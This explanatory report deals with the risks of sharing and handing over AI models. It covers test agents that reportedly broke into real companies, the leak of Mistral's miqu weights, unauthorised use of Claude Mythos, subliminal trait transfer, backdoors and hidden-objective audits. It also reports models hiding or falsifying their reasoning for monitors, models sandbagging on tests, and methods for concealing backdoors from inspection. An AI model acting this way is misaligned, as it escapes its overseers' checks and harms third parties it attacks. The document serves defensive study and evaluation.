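A safety case would also have to show what the model is learning. OpenAI's later analysis of the prototype's training found rising rates of tampering, but at the time nobody was using those figures to decide whether to continue the run. OpenAI now plans to set thresholds for intervening during training. A safety case could state these thresholds in advance, name the person who must act on them, and give evidence that the monitor detects the relevant behaviour.

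The approval would need an end date and a list of changes that would cancel it, such as new tools, a larger group of users or a handover to a tester. It would also need to identify every snapshot it covers, including derived models, because a developer can easily miss one, as the copy OpenAI found on 29 July shows.

All of this takes time, and much of it depends on forecasts that may be wrong. A company can also write a safety case to justify a decision it has already made, so the value of a safety case depends partly on whether someone independent can examine the evidence and reject the argument.

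### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for an industry-wide slowdown in AI development and proposed embedding outside evaluators in the companies. Anthropic committed to embedding evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would too, according to the news agency ANI.

An embedded evaluator could watch a model change without waiting for the developer to hand over a snapshot. The review of the Hugging Face incident shows why this might help. OpenAI asked METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, to analyse the agents' behaviour from 7 to 13 July only, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their 91-page analysis therefore did not cover the sightings in May or the decision on 27 June to let the run continue.

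Anthropic was discussing a review in which METR would see all the transcripts and be able to question the models, but that review would also start after the harm. An evaluator on site in June could have asked why the run was continuing, if the company had let them see security alerts as well as test scores. They might not have been able to stop it, because evaluators who can only advise the company depend on managers to listen, and they cannot warn anyone else if they are not allowed to publish.

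### Keeping the strongest models inside

By November, some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that their companies' newest models could ever be released. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates, who said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and were struggling to make them safe enough to release. Some people wanted to reserve future models for internal use, and others to stop training new ones. Several employees thought that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

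OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins in training. Anthropic also pointed to a recent model whose pre-training it had delayed to improve security.

The sources are anonymous, so outsiders cannot check how widely their colleagues share these fears. But Anthropic's reply fits the events of the summer. OpenAI never intended to release the prototype that broke into Hugging Face, and withholding it from customers did not prevent the break-in. If developers keep their strongest models for internal use, reviews that begin with a planned release will miss them.

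The sources also said that the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the monitors. If so, OpenAI's new rules may be weaker than they look. The agents in July often wrote openly that they were attacking a real company, but a model that hides its reasoning might not. OpenAI's monitors also examine what a model does, which would still help in that case, but subtle sabotage would be harder to recognise from actions alone.

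### Would stricter limits make testing worse?

Developers run these tests to find dangerous abilities before they release a model to the public. If they respond to the intrusions by giving testers less access, they may know less about what they have built. Anthropic values outside partners because they provide an independent assessment and more varied scenarios than it could build alone. AISI had trouble with GPT-5.5 because it had too little opportunity to test.

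Moving all testing in-house would not obviously be safer. The most damaging intrusion happened on OpenAI's own infrastructure, with no outside tester involved. This does not support the idea that handing a model to a tester was the main danger, though it is not a fair comparison of OpenAI with Irregular because the models and tests differed.

Putting conditions on how a test runs would make more sense. The developer and the tester can each confirm that the environment is closed, and both can watch the session live. Neither step hides what the model can do. Anthropic thinks that telling its models which systems were off limits would probably have prevented the intrusions, and doing so would have taken almost no effort.

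Some precautions make a test less informative. OpenAI also disclosed incidents in tests by AISI, which had switched on internet access so that agents could find their own tools, as a real attacker would. A test without internet access might underestimate the agents' abilities. There is a reasonable case for allowing a few such tests under close supervision, with someone ready to stop them at once. But the organisations that agents could reach online have not agreed to take part, and the developer has no right to put them at risk just to get a realistic result.

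## Mistral's leaked prototype and the unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview

In January 2024, an employee of one of Mistral's customers put a copy of an unreleased model's weights on the internet. Mistral, a French AI company, could not get it back. In April 2026, outsiders reportedly used Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had offered only to selected organisations. There are no reports that the outsiders obtained its weights, so Anthropic could still cut off their access.

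### The file called miqu

On or about 28 January 2024, a user named "Miqu Dev" posted files on Hugging Face under the name miqu-1-70b, VentureBeat reported. The same day an anonymous user, possibly the same person, linked to them on the message board 4chan. The model beat every language model except GPT-4 on one benchmark, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*. The model's instructions for use matched those of Mistral's models, and some people suspected the company had leaked it on purpose.

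A few days later, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed the leak on "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" and said the model was old. To start working with a few customers quickly, Mistral had retrained Llama 2, whose weights Meta had already released. Pre-training finished in September 2023, on the day Mistral released its own first model, Mistral 7B.

The leaked model was therefore about four months old. Neither outlet mentions what safety training or tests it had received, so it may have been a finished product for those few customers. Mensch's post made its descent from Llama 2 public, although investigators can sometimes work out a model's descent from its weights alone. It is unclear whether the customers already knew.

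Someone had also quantised the file, compressing it by storing each weight less precisely. The "70b" in the name stands for 70 billion weights, which fill 140 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits each but only 35 at 4 bits, small enough for a cheap memory stick. In its report on securing model weights, RAND (2024) expected theft of leading models to be easier to notice because they run to terabytes. Compression reduces that advantage.

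Mensch left a comment on Hugging Face suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution", but he did not ask the site to remove the files. Not requesting removal was probably sensible. Hugging Face could have deleted its own copy, but Mistral would still have had to find everyone who had downloaded the files and persuade them to delete theirs. By the time Mensch confirmed the leak, another user had converted the compressed file back into an uncompressed format, and a machine learning scientist at JP Morgan was predicting that fine-tuned versions would soon follow.

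An earlier leak, in March 2023, put the weights of LLaMA online after Meta had shared them with approved researchers. RAND cites this leak and Mistral's as evidence that one of the most capable models of its time has leaked irreversibly in at least one case, "and arguably two". To use stolen weights, a thief needs only some computing power and knowledge of the model's structure, which the weights may reveal. RAND estimated that running a model costs less than a cent per thousand words or so of text.

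### Outsiders in the Mythos preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but said it would not release the model generally because it was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Instead, it set up Project Glasswing, whose members could use the model to look for weaknesses in their own products before attackers had anything similar. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026) named Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco among them. About 40 organisations had access at first.

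Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model regularly since the day it was announced. They had reportedly gained access through a contractor's environment. Bloomberg relied on documents and one anonymous source, and according to SiliconANGLE (2026), Bloomberg also saw screenshots and a live demonstration. Together, these are fairly good evidence that the group had access.

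The evidence about what the group did with Mythos is weaker. The group reportedly avoided cybersecurity work and, according to Landymore's *Rogue Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Dangerous New Mythos AI*, was interested in "playing around" with new models. But Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* (2026) reports that the group itself talked to Bloomberg, and people who have used a restricted model without permission have an obvious reason to say they did nothing harmful with it.

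Anthropic said it was investigating "a report claiming unauthorized access" through "one of our third-party vendor environments". It had found no sign that the activity went beyond the vendor or affected its own systems, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*. Landymore reports that Anthropic had found no evidence of unauthorised access to Mythos at all, but this looks like a misreading, since several other outlets report the narrower statement.

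The narrower statement also leaves open the main question of who was sending requests to Mythos. People can use the model from a vendor's environment, so a breach confined to that environment could still give outsiders everything they wanted. The assurance that Anthropic's own systems were unaffected is mainly reassuring about the model's weights and the company's other data.

Anthropic does not appear to have published the result of its investigation. In the weeks after Bloomberg's report, it had not confirmed how the group got in, whether it had cut them off, or whether they had used the model's offensive abilities, according to VKTR. AI Pulse's *US government suspects China-linked group accessed powerful AI model* (2026), a short summary of an article in The Verge, reports that the group had access for two weeks before someone cut it off. This is the only account of how the episode ended,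 and it would place the end at about the time of Bloomberg's report. The source is thin, but the date is plausible because Anthropic would have had good reason to act once journalists asked about the group.

A more serious allegation followed in June. In *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, Albergotti (2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said the White House restricted access to Mythos partly because it suspected that a group linked to China had used the model. Fortune (2026) reports that the basis for this suspicion was unclear, and that Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations. None of these reports connects the alleged group with the people on the forum.

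David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, had already drawn a similar conclusion in April. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, that if a random online group could get in, China had too. The worry is reasonable, and a company planning its defences should probably assume something like it, but it adds no evidence to the White House's suspicion that China had access.

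### Who needed what

The Mistral leak required someone who could copy the weights, which many employees of an early customer do not need to do. An employee who wants to know whether a model can summarise contracts can send it contracts and read the answers without access to the weights file. RAND similarly argues that most uses of a model by a developer's own staff do not require free access to read the weights, so an organisation can put them behind an interface that resists copying.

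Some customers need the weights on their own machines, for example because they are not allowed to send confidential records to anyone else. The developer could still ask these customers to limit how many people can read the weights file.

The weak point with Mythos was the list of authorised users. Lindner estimated that thousands of people probably had access across the 40 or so companies, and thought a leak was close to inevitable. A simple calculation supports him. Suppose each organisation independently has a 1% chance of letting an outsider in. The chance that at least one of 40 does so is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%. By late May the project had grown to roughly 200 organisations, according to IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*, which raises the chance to about 87%. The 1% is invented, and the real figure must vary a lot between organisations, but for any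 plausible value the combined chance rises quickly as organisations are added.

The unauthorised access reportedly came through a contractor that did evaluation work for Anthropic, not through any of the 40 partners. A developer that carefully vets its launch partners can overlook the firms that were already working with its models before the launch. These may include the firms with the earliest access, so a need-to-know list would have to start with them.

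### What logs can and cannot catch

Unlike Mistral with its leaked file, Anthropic could log the use of Mythos. Yet Anthropic's statement refers to "a report", which suggests that the company may have learned of the group from Bloomberg.

One possible reason is that misuse monitors mostly look for harmful requests. If the group did avoid cybersecurity, its requests may have looked like anyone else's. To catch the group, Anthropic would have needed to notice that unauthorised people were using a legitimate access route, for instance because a contractor's account was active at unusual hours or used for work unrelated to the contract. The contractor is better placed to notice this because it knows what its staff should be doing.

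Logs also help developers investigate incidents afterwards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched roughly 481 million transcripts after the intrusions by its models during security tests. An automated first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the known incidents again but no others that were as bad or worse.

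Anthropic widened the search this far because its July scan had missed some transcripts. The missed transcripts included a fourth intrusion, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026. Even a developer with good records can therefore miss an incident if it searches only the records it believes are relevant, and Mistral could not have made a comparable search.

Some customers pay for "zero data retention", under which the developer does not store their requests. This protects trade secrets, but presumably also removes records that a later investigation would need. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that Anthropic introduced a system in September 2026 that combines zero data retention with automated monitoring for misuse. Such monitoring can catch a dangerous request as it arrives, but it would help less if Anthropic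 realised three months later that it should have been looking for something else.

### Cutting off access, and suing

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* explains that the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic disabled the models within hours, which is the clearest demonstration that a developer can end hosted access. However, IBTimes UK writes that some American partners kept their access to Claude Mythos Preview.

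No order could have withdrawn access to miqu once it had leaked. Access to Mythos could be withdrawn, but a developer can only withdraw access it knows about, and the forum group reportedly used the model for two weeks. Mythos's main danger is that it finds flaws in software, and two weeks could be plenty of time for a group that intended harm.

Contracts matter more once a developer has handed over a model's weights. Mistral presumably had terms with its early customer that forbade publication, and could have claimed damages for the breach. Neither VentureBeat nor The Decoder reports that it did so. Mensch's relaxed tone suggests that he saw little to gain from a dispute with a customer over an old model. The contract also did not bind the people who downloaded the file from Hugging Face.

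For a contractor with hosted access, the most useful contract terms would probably be those that apply before any lawsuit. The developer could require separate accounts for each person, the right to inspect the contractor's logs, and notice within a day of any suspected intrusion. It could also require the contractor to close the accounts of people who leave the project. Anthropic's terms with its vendor are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the vendor broke them or whether they were too weak. Whether a company must also tell the authorities about a leak depends on the law where it operates.

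### Marking each copy

Mensch described the leaked file as "watermarked". A developer can watermark weights by making tiny changes to selected numbers according to a secret pattern. If every recipient gets a different pattern, the developer can tell from a leaked copy which recipient it was given to.

Suppose a developer sends weights to 40 recipients and has to mark each copy with a different code made of binary digits, or bits. Five bits give only 2⁵ = 32 codes, while six give 2⁶ = 64, so the mark needs at least six bits.

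In practice, six bits would be far too fragile. If whoever leaks the file first compresses or fine-tunes it, and this flips each bit of the mark with a probability of 10%, all six bits survive with a probability of 0.9⁶, or about 53%. Because 40 of the 64 codes are assigned to recipients, a damaged mark will often point to the wrong one. If the alteration scrambled the mark completely, the developer would read a random code, which would match one of the recipients 62.5% of the time, and could accuse an innocent customer of the leak.

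The developer can make errors less likely by repeating each bit five times and taking the majority. A bit then comes out wrong only if at least three of its five copies flip, which happens about 0.9% of the time. The whole code is read correctly about 95% of the time, but it takes up 30 bits instead of six. Longer codes also make chance matches rare. If the developer gives each of the 40 recipients a different 20-bit code, a random code matches one of them only about once in 26,000 tries.

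A model with billions of weights has plenty of room for 30 bits, or for 3,000, but the bits can't be assumed to fail independently. Rounding all the weights coarsely may erase every copy of every bit at once, however often the bits are repeated. Two recipients can also locate part of the mark by comparing their files.

Even a perfect mark can help trace a leak only after it happens, and only if the developer obtains the leaked copy. The mark identifies the recipient whose copy escaped, which might be a company with thousands of employees or the victim of a theft. It can still prevent some leaks, because a customer that knows its copy is traceable has a reason to guard it. Mistral's customer may not have told the employee who leaked the prototype that the copy was traceable.

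Mistral's watermark is not known to have identified anyone. Mensch knew within days that the leak came from a customer's employee, but he could have learned this from either the watermark or the customer. He does not seem to have said whether each customer's copy carried a different mark. If they were all the same, the watermark could only have shown that the file came from Mistral. It is also unclear whether the mark survived compression or whether Mistral added it afterwards.

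With hosted access there is no copy to mark, but the log serves the same purpose by recording which account sent each request. It also has the same limitation, because it does not show who was using a contractor's account.

### RAND's security levels

RAND studied how much protection a model's weights should have. It interviewed 32 experts, including people from government, the security industry and AI companies, and described 38 distinct ways of attacking weights. It defined five security levels according to the attackers a developer could expect to stop.

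| Level | Attackers that the defences should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort or attack many targets indiscriminately |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by the world's leading state hackers |
| SL5 | Most of the top-priority operations of those same states, though only "plausibly" |

SL3 is the relevant level because an insider leaked Mistral's model, but that insider was at the customer. If a developer reaches SL3 in its own data centre and then sends the weights to a firm at SL1, the weights are protected only to SL1.

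The levels do not cover the Mythos incident well. RAND deliberately limited its report to the theft, copying or imitation of weights, and excluded the misuse of legitimate interfaces. A developer could in principle reach SL5 and still let the wrong person send requests to the model. The levels also do not cover what a contractor learns about how the model works, although RAND published a parallel set of five levels for that knowledge in July 2026.

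Outsiders have little information about which level a developer has reached. The speaker in *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights published by the research organisation FAR.AI, says that developers' levels are not publicly stated anywhere, and offers a personal estimate instead. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a detailed standard for the top level, appeared in its first revision only in 2026, so a developer wanting to claim SL5 before then had no such standard to measure itself against.

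Developers' own publications in 2026 were more piecemeal. At the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) listed changes the company had made over the previous month and conceded that its summer incidents reflected "a failure of operational security". Those incidents involved models getting out of tests, whereas the Mythos case involved people using a model without authorisation. Both involved an outside firm's environment, however, and Anthropic seems to have known too little about what was happening there. The frank admission is welcome, but developers and partners deciding whether to trust each other would learn more from an independent audit against RAND's levels.

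### The case for sharing early anyway

Anthropic could have avoided the incident by not sharing Mythos with anyone, but many serious flaws would have gone unnoticed for longer. By Anthropic's count, the preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity between April and late May, IBTimes UK reports. Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, found 2,000 bugs in its critical systems, 400 of them in the two most serious categories. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser.

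These figures come from organisations with an interest in the project's success, and a count of flaws does not show how many of them attackers would have found. Some people also doubted that the model was as dangerous as Anthropic claimed. Sam Altman, who runs Anthropic's main competitor, called its promotion "fear-based marketing". If Altman was right, both the early testing and the access that the forum group obtained were less valuable.

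Based on what is publicly known, the exchange looks worthwhile. The partners fixed many flaws, and nobody has shown that the outsiders did any damage. That judgement would change if the White House's suspicion proved correct, because a capable attacker could have used the same weeks to find flaws the partners had not yet fixed.

The right number of partners is less obvious. The risk grows with each one, as the 1% example shows, but the benefit of adding another does not necessarily shrink. An electricity company is the best judge of its own software and is often the only party able to repair it, so the 200th partner may be as valuable as the 20th. A short list also leaves out organisations that ought to be on it. When the news broke, the forum group had been using Mythos while CISA, the US agency responsible for defending civilian government networks, had no access, according to Tech Brew.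 Landymore writes that the European Union did not have the model either, although its officials had met Anthropic at least three times since the announcement.

For most early testing, hosted access seems better than sharing the weights. Anthropic's partners found their flaws without holding the weights. Mistral wanted to start working with customers quickly, and it could have done much of that with a hosted model unless those customers insisted on running it themselves. The leak did Mistral little harm because the model was old and the company had better ones on the way. A developer that sends its newest weights to a customer could be harmed more if they leak.

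## Experiments on what a recipient inherits and can detect

A company that receives an early snapshot of a model usually relies on the developer's account of how the model was made. If that account is wrong or incomplete, the company may not know that the model inherited behaviours from an earlier model, or that someone planted a backdoor (behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present). Researchers study these risks mainly by building models with known faults, because they can check a detection method only if they already know which faults are present. Their experiments are good evidence of what can go wrong, but much weaker evidence of how often it does in real handovers.

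### Traits that pass through numbers

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a model trained on another model's output can acquire that model's traits even when the output seems unrelated to them. Removing suspicious answers before distillation may therefore not be enough to keep those traits from being passed on.

Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, ran the best-known version of the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small model with public weights. They instructed one copy, the teacher, to love cats, then asked it to continue short lists of numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything except correctly formatted numbers, and fine-tuned a second copy, the student, on the rest. The student never saw the instruction about cats. They then asked the student to name its favourite animal in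 50 differently worded questions.

Two students were trained on the same 25,800 examples using different methods. One used a low-rank adapter, which leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small correction to add to them. It named cats 87% of the time. The other, which could change all its weights, named cats 3% of the time. Companies often use adapters because they are cheaper to train.

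Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, had also found no transfer when all the weights could change, and concluded that adapters caused the effect. Feng and colleagues showed that this conclusion was wrong, at least for the Qwen model, because with 500,000 examples the preference passed on strongly even when all the weights could change. However, Feng and colleagues picked the training speed that produced the strongest preference for each method, so 87% is closer to a worst case than to a typical result. Nief and colleagues also found no effect in another model, Llama 3.1.

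Whether the trait appears can depend on the training method, which makes data harder to check before passing it on. A supplier could train a test model on the data, see nothing unusual, and sell the data to a customer whose training method brings out the trait.

Inspecting the data may not help either. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, counted how often each number came first in a biased teacher's answers, then made artificial lists by drawing numbers at random with the same frequencies. In small models from the Pythia family, these lists still produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer, although no single list contained anything a reader could object to. In models from the OLMo family, they produced only 5% to 36%, so the order of the numbers or their relation to the question must matter more there.

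Even a recipient that knows the teacher's bias may test for the wrong thing. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports experiments with 30 cities, 30 animals and 30 colours. Preferences for similar items tended to rise together, and a competing item often gained more than the teacher's favourite.

Most studies use preferences as simple as liking cats, which is harmless. Jan Dubiński and colleagues have since reported that learned capabilities and backdoors can transfer too. Feng and colleagues ran only preliminary experiments with more complex traits, and consider it an open question which complex traits transfer this way.

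### Why a shared starting model matters

Cloud and colleagues found that the number lists passed the teacher's trait to the student when both started from the same model, but not when they started from different ones. They also gave a mathematical explanation, which is fairly easy to follow in simplified form.

The teacher and student share the starting weights *w*. The teacher's weights become *w* + *d*, where *d* is the small change that gave it the trait. The student starts at *w*, so its outputs initially differ from the teacher's by about *Jd*, where *J* is the matrix of each output's sensitivity to each weight. One training step to shrink the squared gap changes the student's weights by a positive multiple of *J*ᵀ*Jd*. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is the same multiple of *d*ᵀ*J*ᵀ*Jd*, which equals |*Jd*|² and so cannot be negative.

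The student therefore moves towards the teacher's weights, or at least not away from them, whatever the training examples are about. A student that starts from different weights has different sensitivities, so this guarantee doesn't hold. The argument covers only small changes, and a step in roughly the right direction may not transfer the whole trait.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers a related explanation. Researchers can push a model towards a trait by adding a pattern to its internal activity. In experiments with ten traits, such patterns fitted the output of the model they came from better than that of other models. The signal therefore seems to depend partly on details of one model's internal workings.

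Tang and colleagues tested how closely the teacher's and student's starting models must match for a bias to transfer. They trained many students on numbers generated by a teacher biased toward a chosen animal, and counted the students whose preference for that animal exceeded that of every control student. When teacher and student came from the same Pythia model, 97% of students passed this test, and the median gain among them was 35.3 percentage points. When the two models differed in both their starting weights and the order of their training data, 19% passed, with a median gain of 0.8 points, though the largest gain in that group was 61.1 points. A shared starting model makes transfer much stronger, but large transfer can occasionally occur without one.

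They also compared 13 snapshots of one Pythia model, which matters for unfinished models. They trained students from each snapshot on numbers from teachers based on every snapshot, including its own. Early snapshots neither passed on nor acquired much. Both abilities grew later in training, though not always together. Numbers from a teacher based on the snapshot at step 85,000 of 143,000 affected students from later snapshots more than students from that same snapshot. So if a developer trains an early snapshot on its own output and sees no change, the output may still affect a later one.

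Most of these detailed experiments used a model with 160 million weights, which is tiny by current standards. In Pythia, the strongest transfer between different models often appeared only after so much training that the student's general language ability had declined. A commercial developer would probably notice the decline and stop training earlier.

A recipient judging the risk needs to know which model supplied the starting weights and which models wrote the training data. The names of the models that wrote the data are more useful than a vendor's statement that it used "synthetic data".

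### Backdoors and further training

An inherited trait can depend on the model's standing instructions. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen model on number lists to give it a preference for wolves, with instructions saying it was ChatGPT. Under those same instructions, 97.9% of its answers about its favourite animal mentioned wolves. Under Qwen's usual instructions, only 0.9% did, compared with 8.9% before the training. The result looks much like a backdoor, although nobody had planted a trigger. A recipient that tested the model only under Qwen's usual instructions would have missed the preference.

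Deliberate backdoors are more worrying because whoever plants one can choose what it does. The classic work is *Sleeper Agents: Training Deceptive LLMs that Persist Through Safety Training* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. They built the deceptive models themselves, so the paper shows that such behaviour can survive safety training, not that it is common. The paper is also more than two years old, and models and training methods have changed a great deal since.

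Later, less direct evidence comes from prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards. Yixin Tan and colleagues found that prompts developed on a pretrained model worked better on models fine-tuned from it than prompts developed on unrelated models did, according to *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026). The weaknesses these prompts exploit are not backdoors, since nobody put them there on purpose. But the finding suggests that fine-tuning often leaves a parent's faults in place, so a recipient would want to know which faults people have already found in the parent.

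A backdoor can also enter during safety training. Other researchers have built test models by corrupting part of the human feedback used at that stage. These models refuse harmful requests normally unless the trigger is present. A record of safety training therefore does not rule out a backdoor, and an ordinary test of refusals would probably not reveal one.

Extra safety training is still worthwhile for a recipient when a snapshot has had too little of it, but it doesn't replace looking for a backdoor. Passing ordinary tests afterwards is weak evidence that a backdoor is gone.

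### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how others scored its work and to conceal that it was doing so. They then asked four teams, who did not know the objective, to investigate the model. Three of the four found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). In a separate experiment by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, some models deliberately underperformed on tests, and access to the models' answers alone was not enough to identify which ones.

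These results do not establish that auditors need the weights or the training data. The concealed behaviour differed between the two games, and four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from skill or luck. The teams also cannot replay a game once they know the answer.

AuditBench gets around this by replacing the human teams with an AI investigator that can start afresh as often as needed. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained them not to confess when asked. One version subtly favours Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. Another gives Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback but treats everyone else normally.

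The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. In every run it could chat with the model under investigation and change that model's standing instructions, and in most runs it also had one extra tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and another model judged whether any of them was right. Sheshadri and colleagues did 16 runs for each combination of investigated model and tool.

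The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone and in 58.0% with the best extra tool. With that tool, a helper model wrote many different openings, and the audited model continued them as plain text outside the usual chat format. Two similar tools reached 53.2% and 51.6%. None of these three tools needs access to the model's weights.

Tools that examine or alter a model's internal activity did less well. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but made the investigator slightly less successful on models with stronger training against confession. One tool, meant to make a model more honest, cut the overall success rate to 22.3%. Models altered this way often gave false confessions, which the investigator wasted time following up.

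These results are encouraging for recipients with hosted access, who cannot examine a model's internal activity. However, an ordinary chat service does not let customers make the model continue plain text outside the chat format. The owner would have to offer this, and could do so for an auditor without handing over the weights. A contract that lets the recipient audit the model should specify access beyond a chat window, such as the ability to have the model continue plain text.

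Success rates also depended heavily on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the models. Averaged over all the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. No tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points in the hardest group. A recipient does not know which group its own model resembles.

Even these figures may overstate the investigator's ability. It had ten guesses, and every model in the benchmark had a hidden behaviour to find. The results therefore do not show how often it would have wrongly flagged a normal model, which a company would want to know before cancelling a contract. The hidden behaviours also came from narrow fine-tuning, which may make them easier to detect than a fault that developed gradually over a long training run. However, Haiku 4.5 is far from the strongest model available in late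 2026, and a better investigator might get better results with the same tools.

### Finding a backdoor in the weights

For backdoors, having the weights makes a much bigger difference. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) introduces a method that compares a fine-tuned model with its base model, the model before fine-tuning. Subtracting the base model's weights leaves only what fine-tuning changed. Singular value decomposition, a standard mathematical technique, then breaks this difference into separate directions and ranks them by size. The method keeps the 20 largest directions for each of two components in every layer.

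While the model runs, the method records how strongly each input pushes the model's internal activity along each direction. A reading outside the range seen so far sets off an alarm. The idea is that a backdoor requires an unusual change to the weights, so its trigger should produce an unusual reading.

False alarms become rarer as the monitor sees more traffic. Suppose it watches *t* directions and has already seen *n* − 1 normal inputs. For any one direction, the next normal input has a 1/*n* chance of giving the highest reading so far and the same chance of giving the lowest. The probability of a false alarm across all *t* directions is therefore at most about 2*t*/*n*. A model with 32 layers and 40 directions per layer has 1,280 directions, so this limit falls to 1% after about 256,000 inputs.

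Zhong and Raghunathan tested nine combinations of training method and trigger. In eight of them, the monitor flagged at least 93% of the answers given when the trigger was present and raised false alarms on fewer than 1% of normal inputs. In the ninth, it flagged only 66.67%, although their summary gives the range as 93% to 100%. They attribute the lower rate to trigger words that were also common in the normal traffic, and report a much better result with different words.

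They also ran the method without the base model, on five models that had acquired backdoors through corrupted safety training. The table shows how often each approach detected the trigger.

| Test model | Weights of the model and its base | Weights of the model only | Answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.72% | 7.35% | 1.92% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 0.32% |
| 3 | 100% | 45.05% | 31.95% |
| 4 | 100% | 43.13% | 2.88% |
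| 5 | 100% | 100% | 7.99% |

The results in the middle column look better than they are, because the monitor raised false alarms on about 10% of normal inputs there, compared with 2% or less in the other two columns. For the first model, it did no better than chance. The last column shows a rival method, BEAT, which needs only the model's answers. Zhong and Raghunathan ran BEAT themselves on more varied and difficult inputs than its creators had used, so it might do better elsewhere.

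A false history could therefore disable one of the better defences. If a vendor claims to have trained a model from scratch, the recipient has no base model to subtract. If the vendor names the wrong base, the difference would presumably contain many changes unrelated to fine-tuning. Investigators can sometimes identify the real base model from other evidence, but they would have to suspect a problem first.

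The monitor also can detect a backdoor only when someone uses the trigger, so it cannot clear a model in advance. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) translates the difference in weights into a ranked list of words, which an auditor could in principle read before the model goes into use. In 11 of 12 test settings, a word naming the backdoor appeared among the first ten. This method needs the base model too.

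Someone who expects such an inspection can prepare for it. Petrowitsch and colleagues found ways to hide a backdoor from methods that compare weights, and other ways to hide it from methods that compare the models' answers or internal activity, but each worked against only one type of method. A recipient with both sets of weights can use both types, which would make a backdoor harder to hide, though someone might still defeat them together.

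With hosted access, the recipient has to rely on the owner to run these checks. That may be good enough when the worry is a disloyal employee or a corrupted dataset, since the owner wants to find the backdoor too. It doesn't help if the owner planted the backdoor. An outside tester with access to the weights could cover both cases, but giving the tester the weights would be another handover, with its own risks.

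### When a test result expires

Even if a recipient audits a snapshot thoroughly and finds nothing wrong, that result no longer covers the model once the recipient fine-tunes it on its own data.

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues showed that fine-tuning models to write insecure code also made them misaligned on subjects unrelated to code, an effect known as emergent misalignment. A recipient that fine-tuned a model for programming and then retested only its programming could miss this misalignment.

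Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the misalignment is broad but uneven across test questions. A short test could happen to use only questions on which the model still behaves well. They also found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could help predict which questions would draw misaligned answers afterwards. If this works on other models, a recipient could concentrate its retesting on those questions.

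Avoiding the problem during training seems harder. Zhang and colleagues tried different learning schedules for one task, but found no strong run that learned the task equally well and stayed better aligned. Anna Soligo and colleagues instead penalised the model for moving too far from its original behaviour, to keep misaligned behaviour within the narrow task.

But this precaution may conflict with the defence against subliminal learning. Feng and colleagues found that hidden preferences transferred more strongly under several standard methods of limiting how much training changes a model. They suggest this happens because a hidden preference is a simple change, which training favours when it cannot make complicated ones. They mostly tested preferences for an animal, a country or a religion, so the result may not hold for every such penalty or every inherited fault. Still, a recipient that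 fine-tunes on another model's output cannot assume the penalty is safe.

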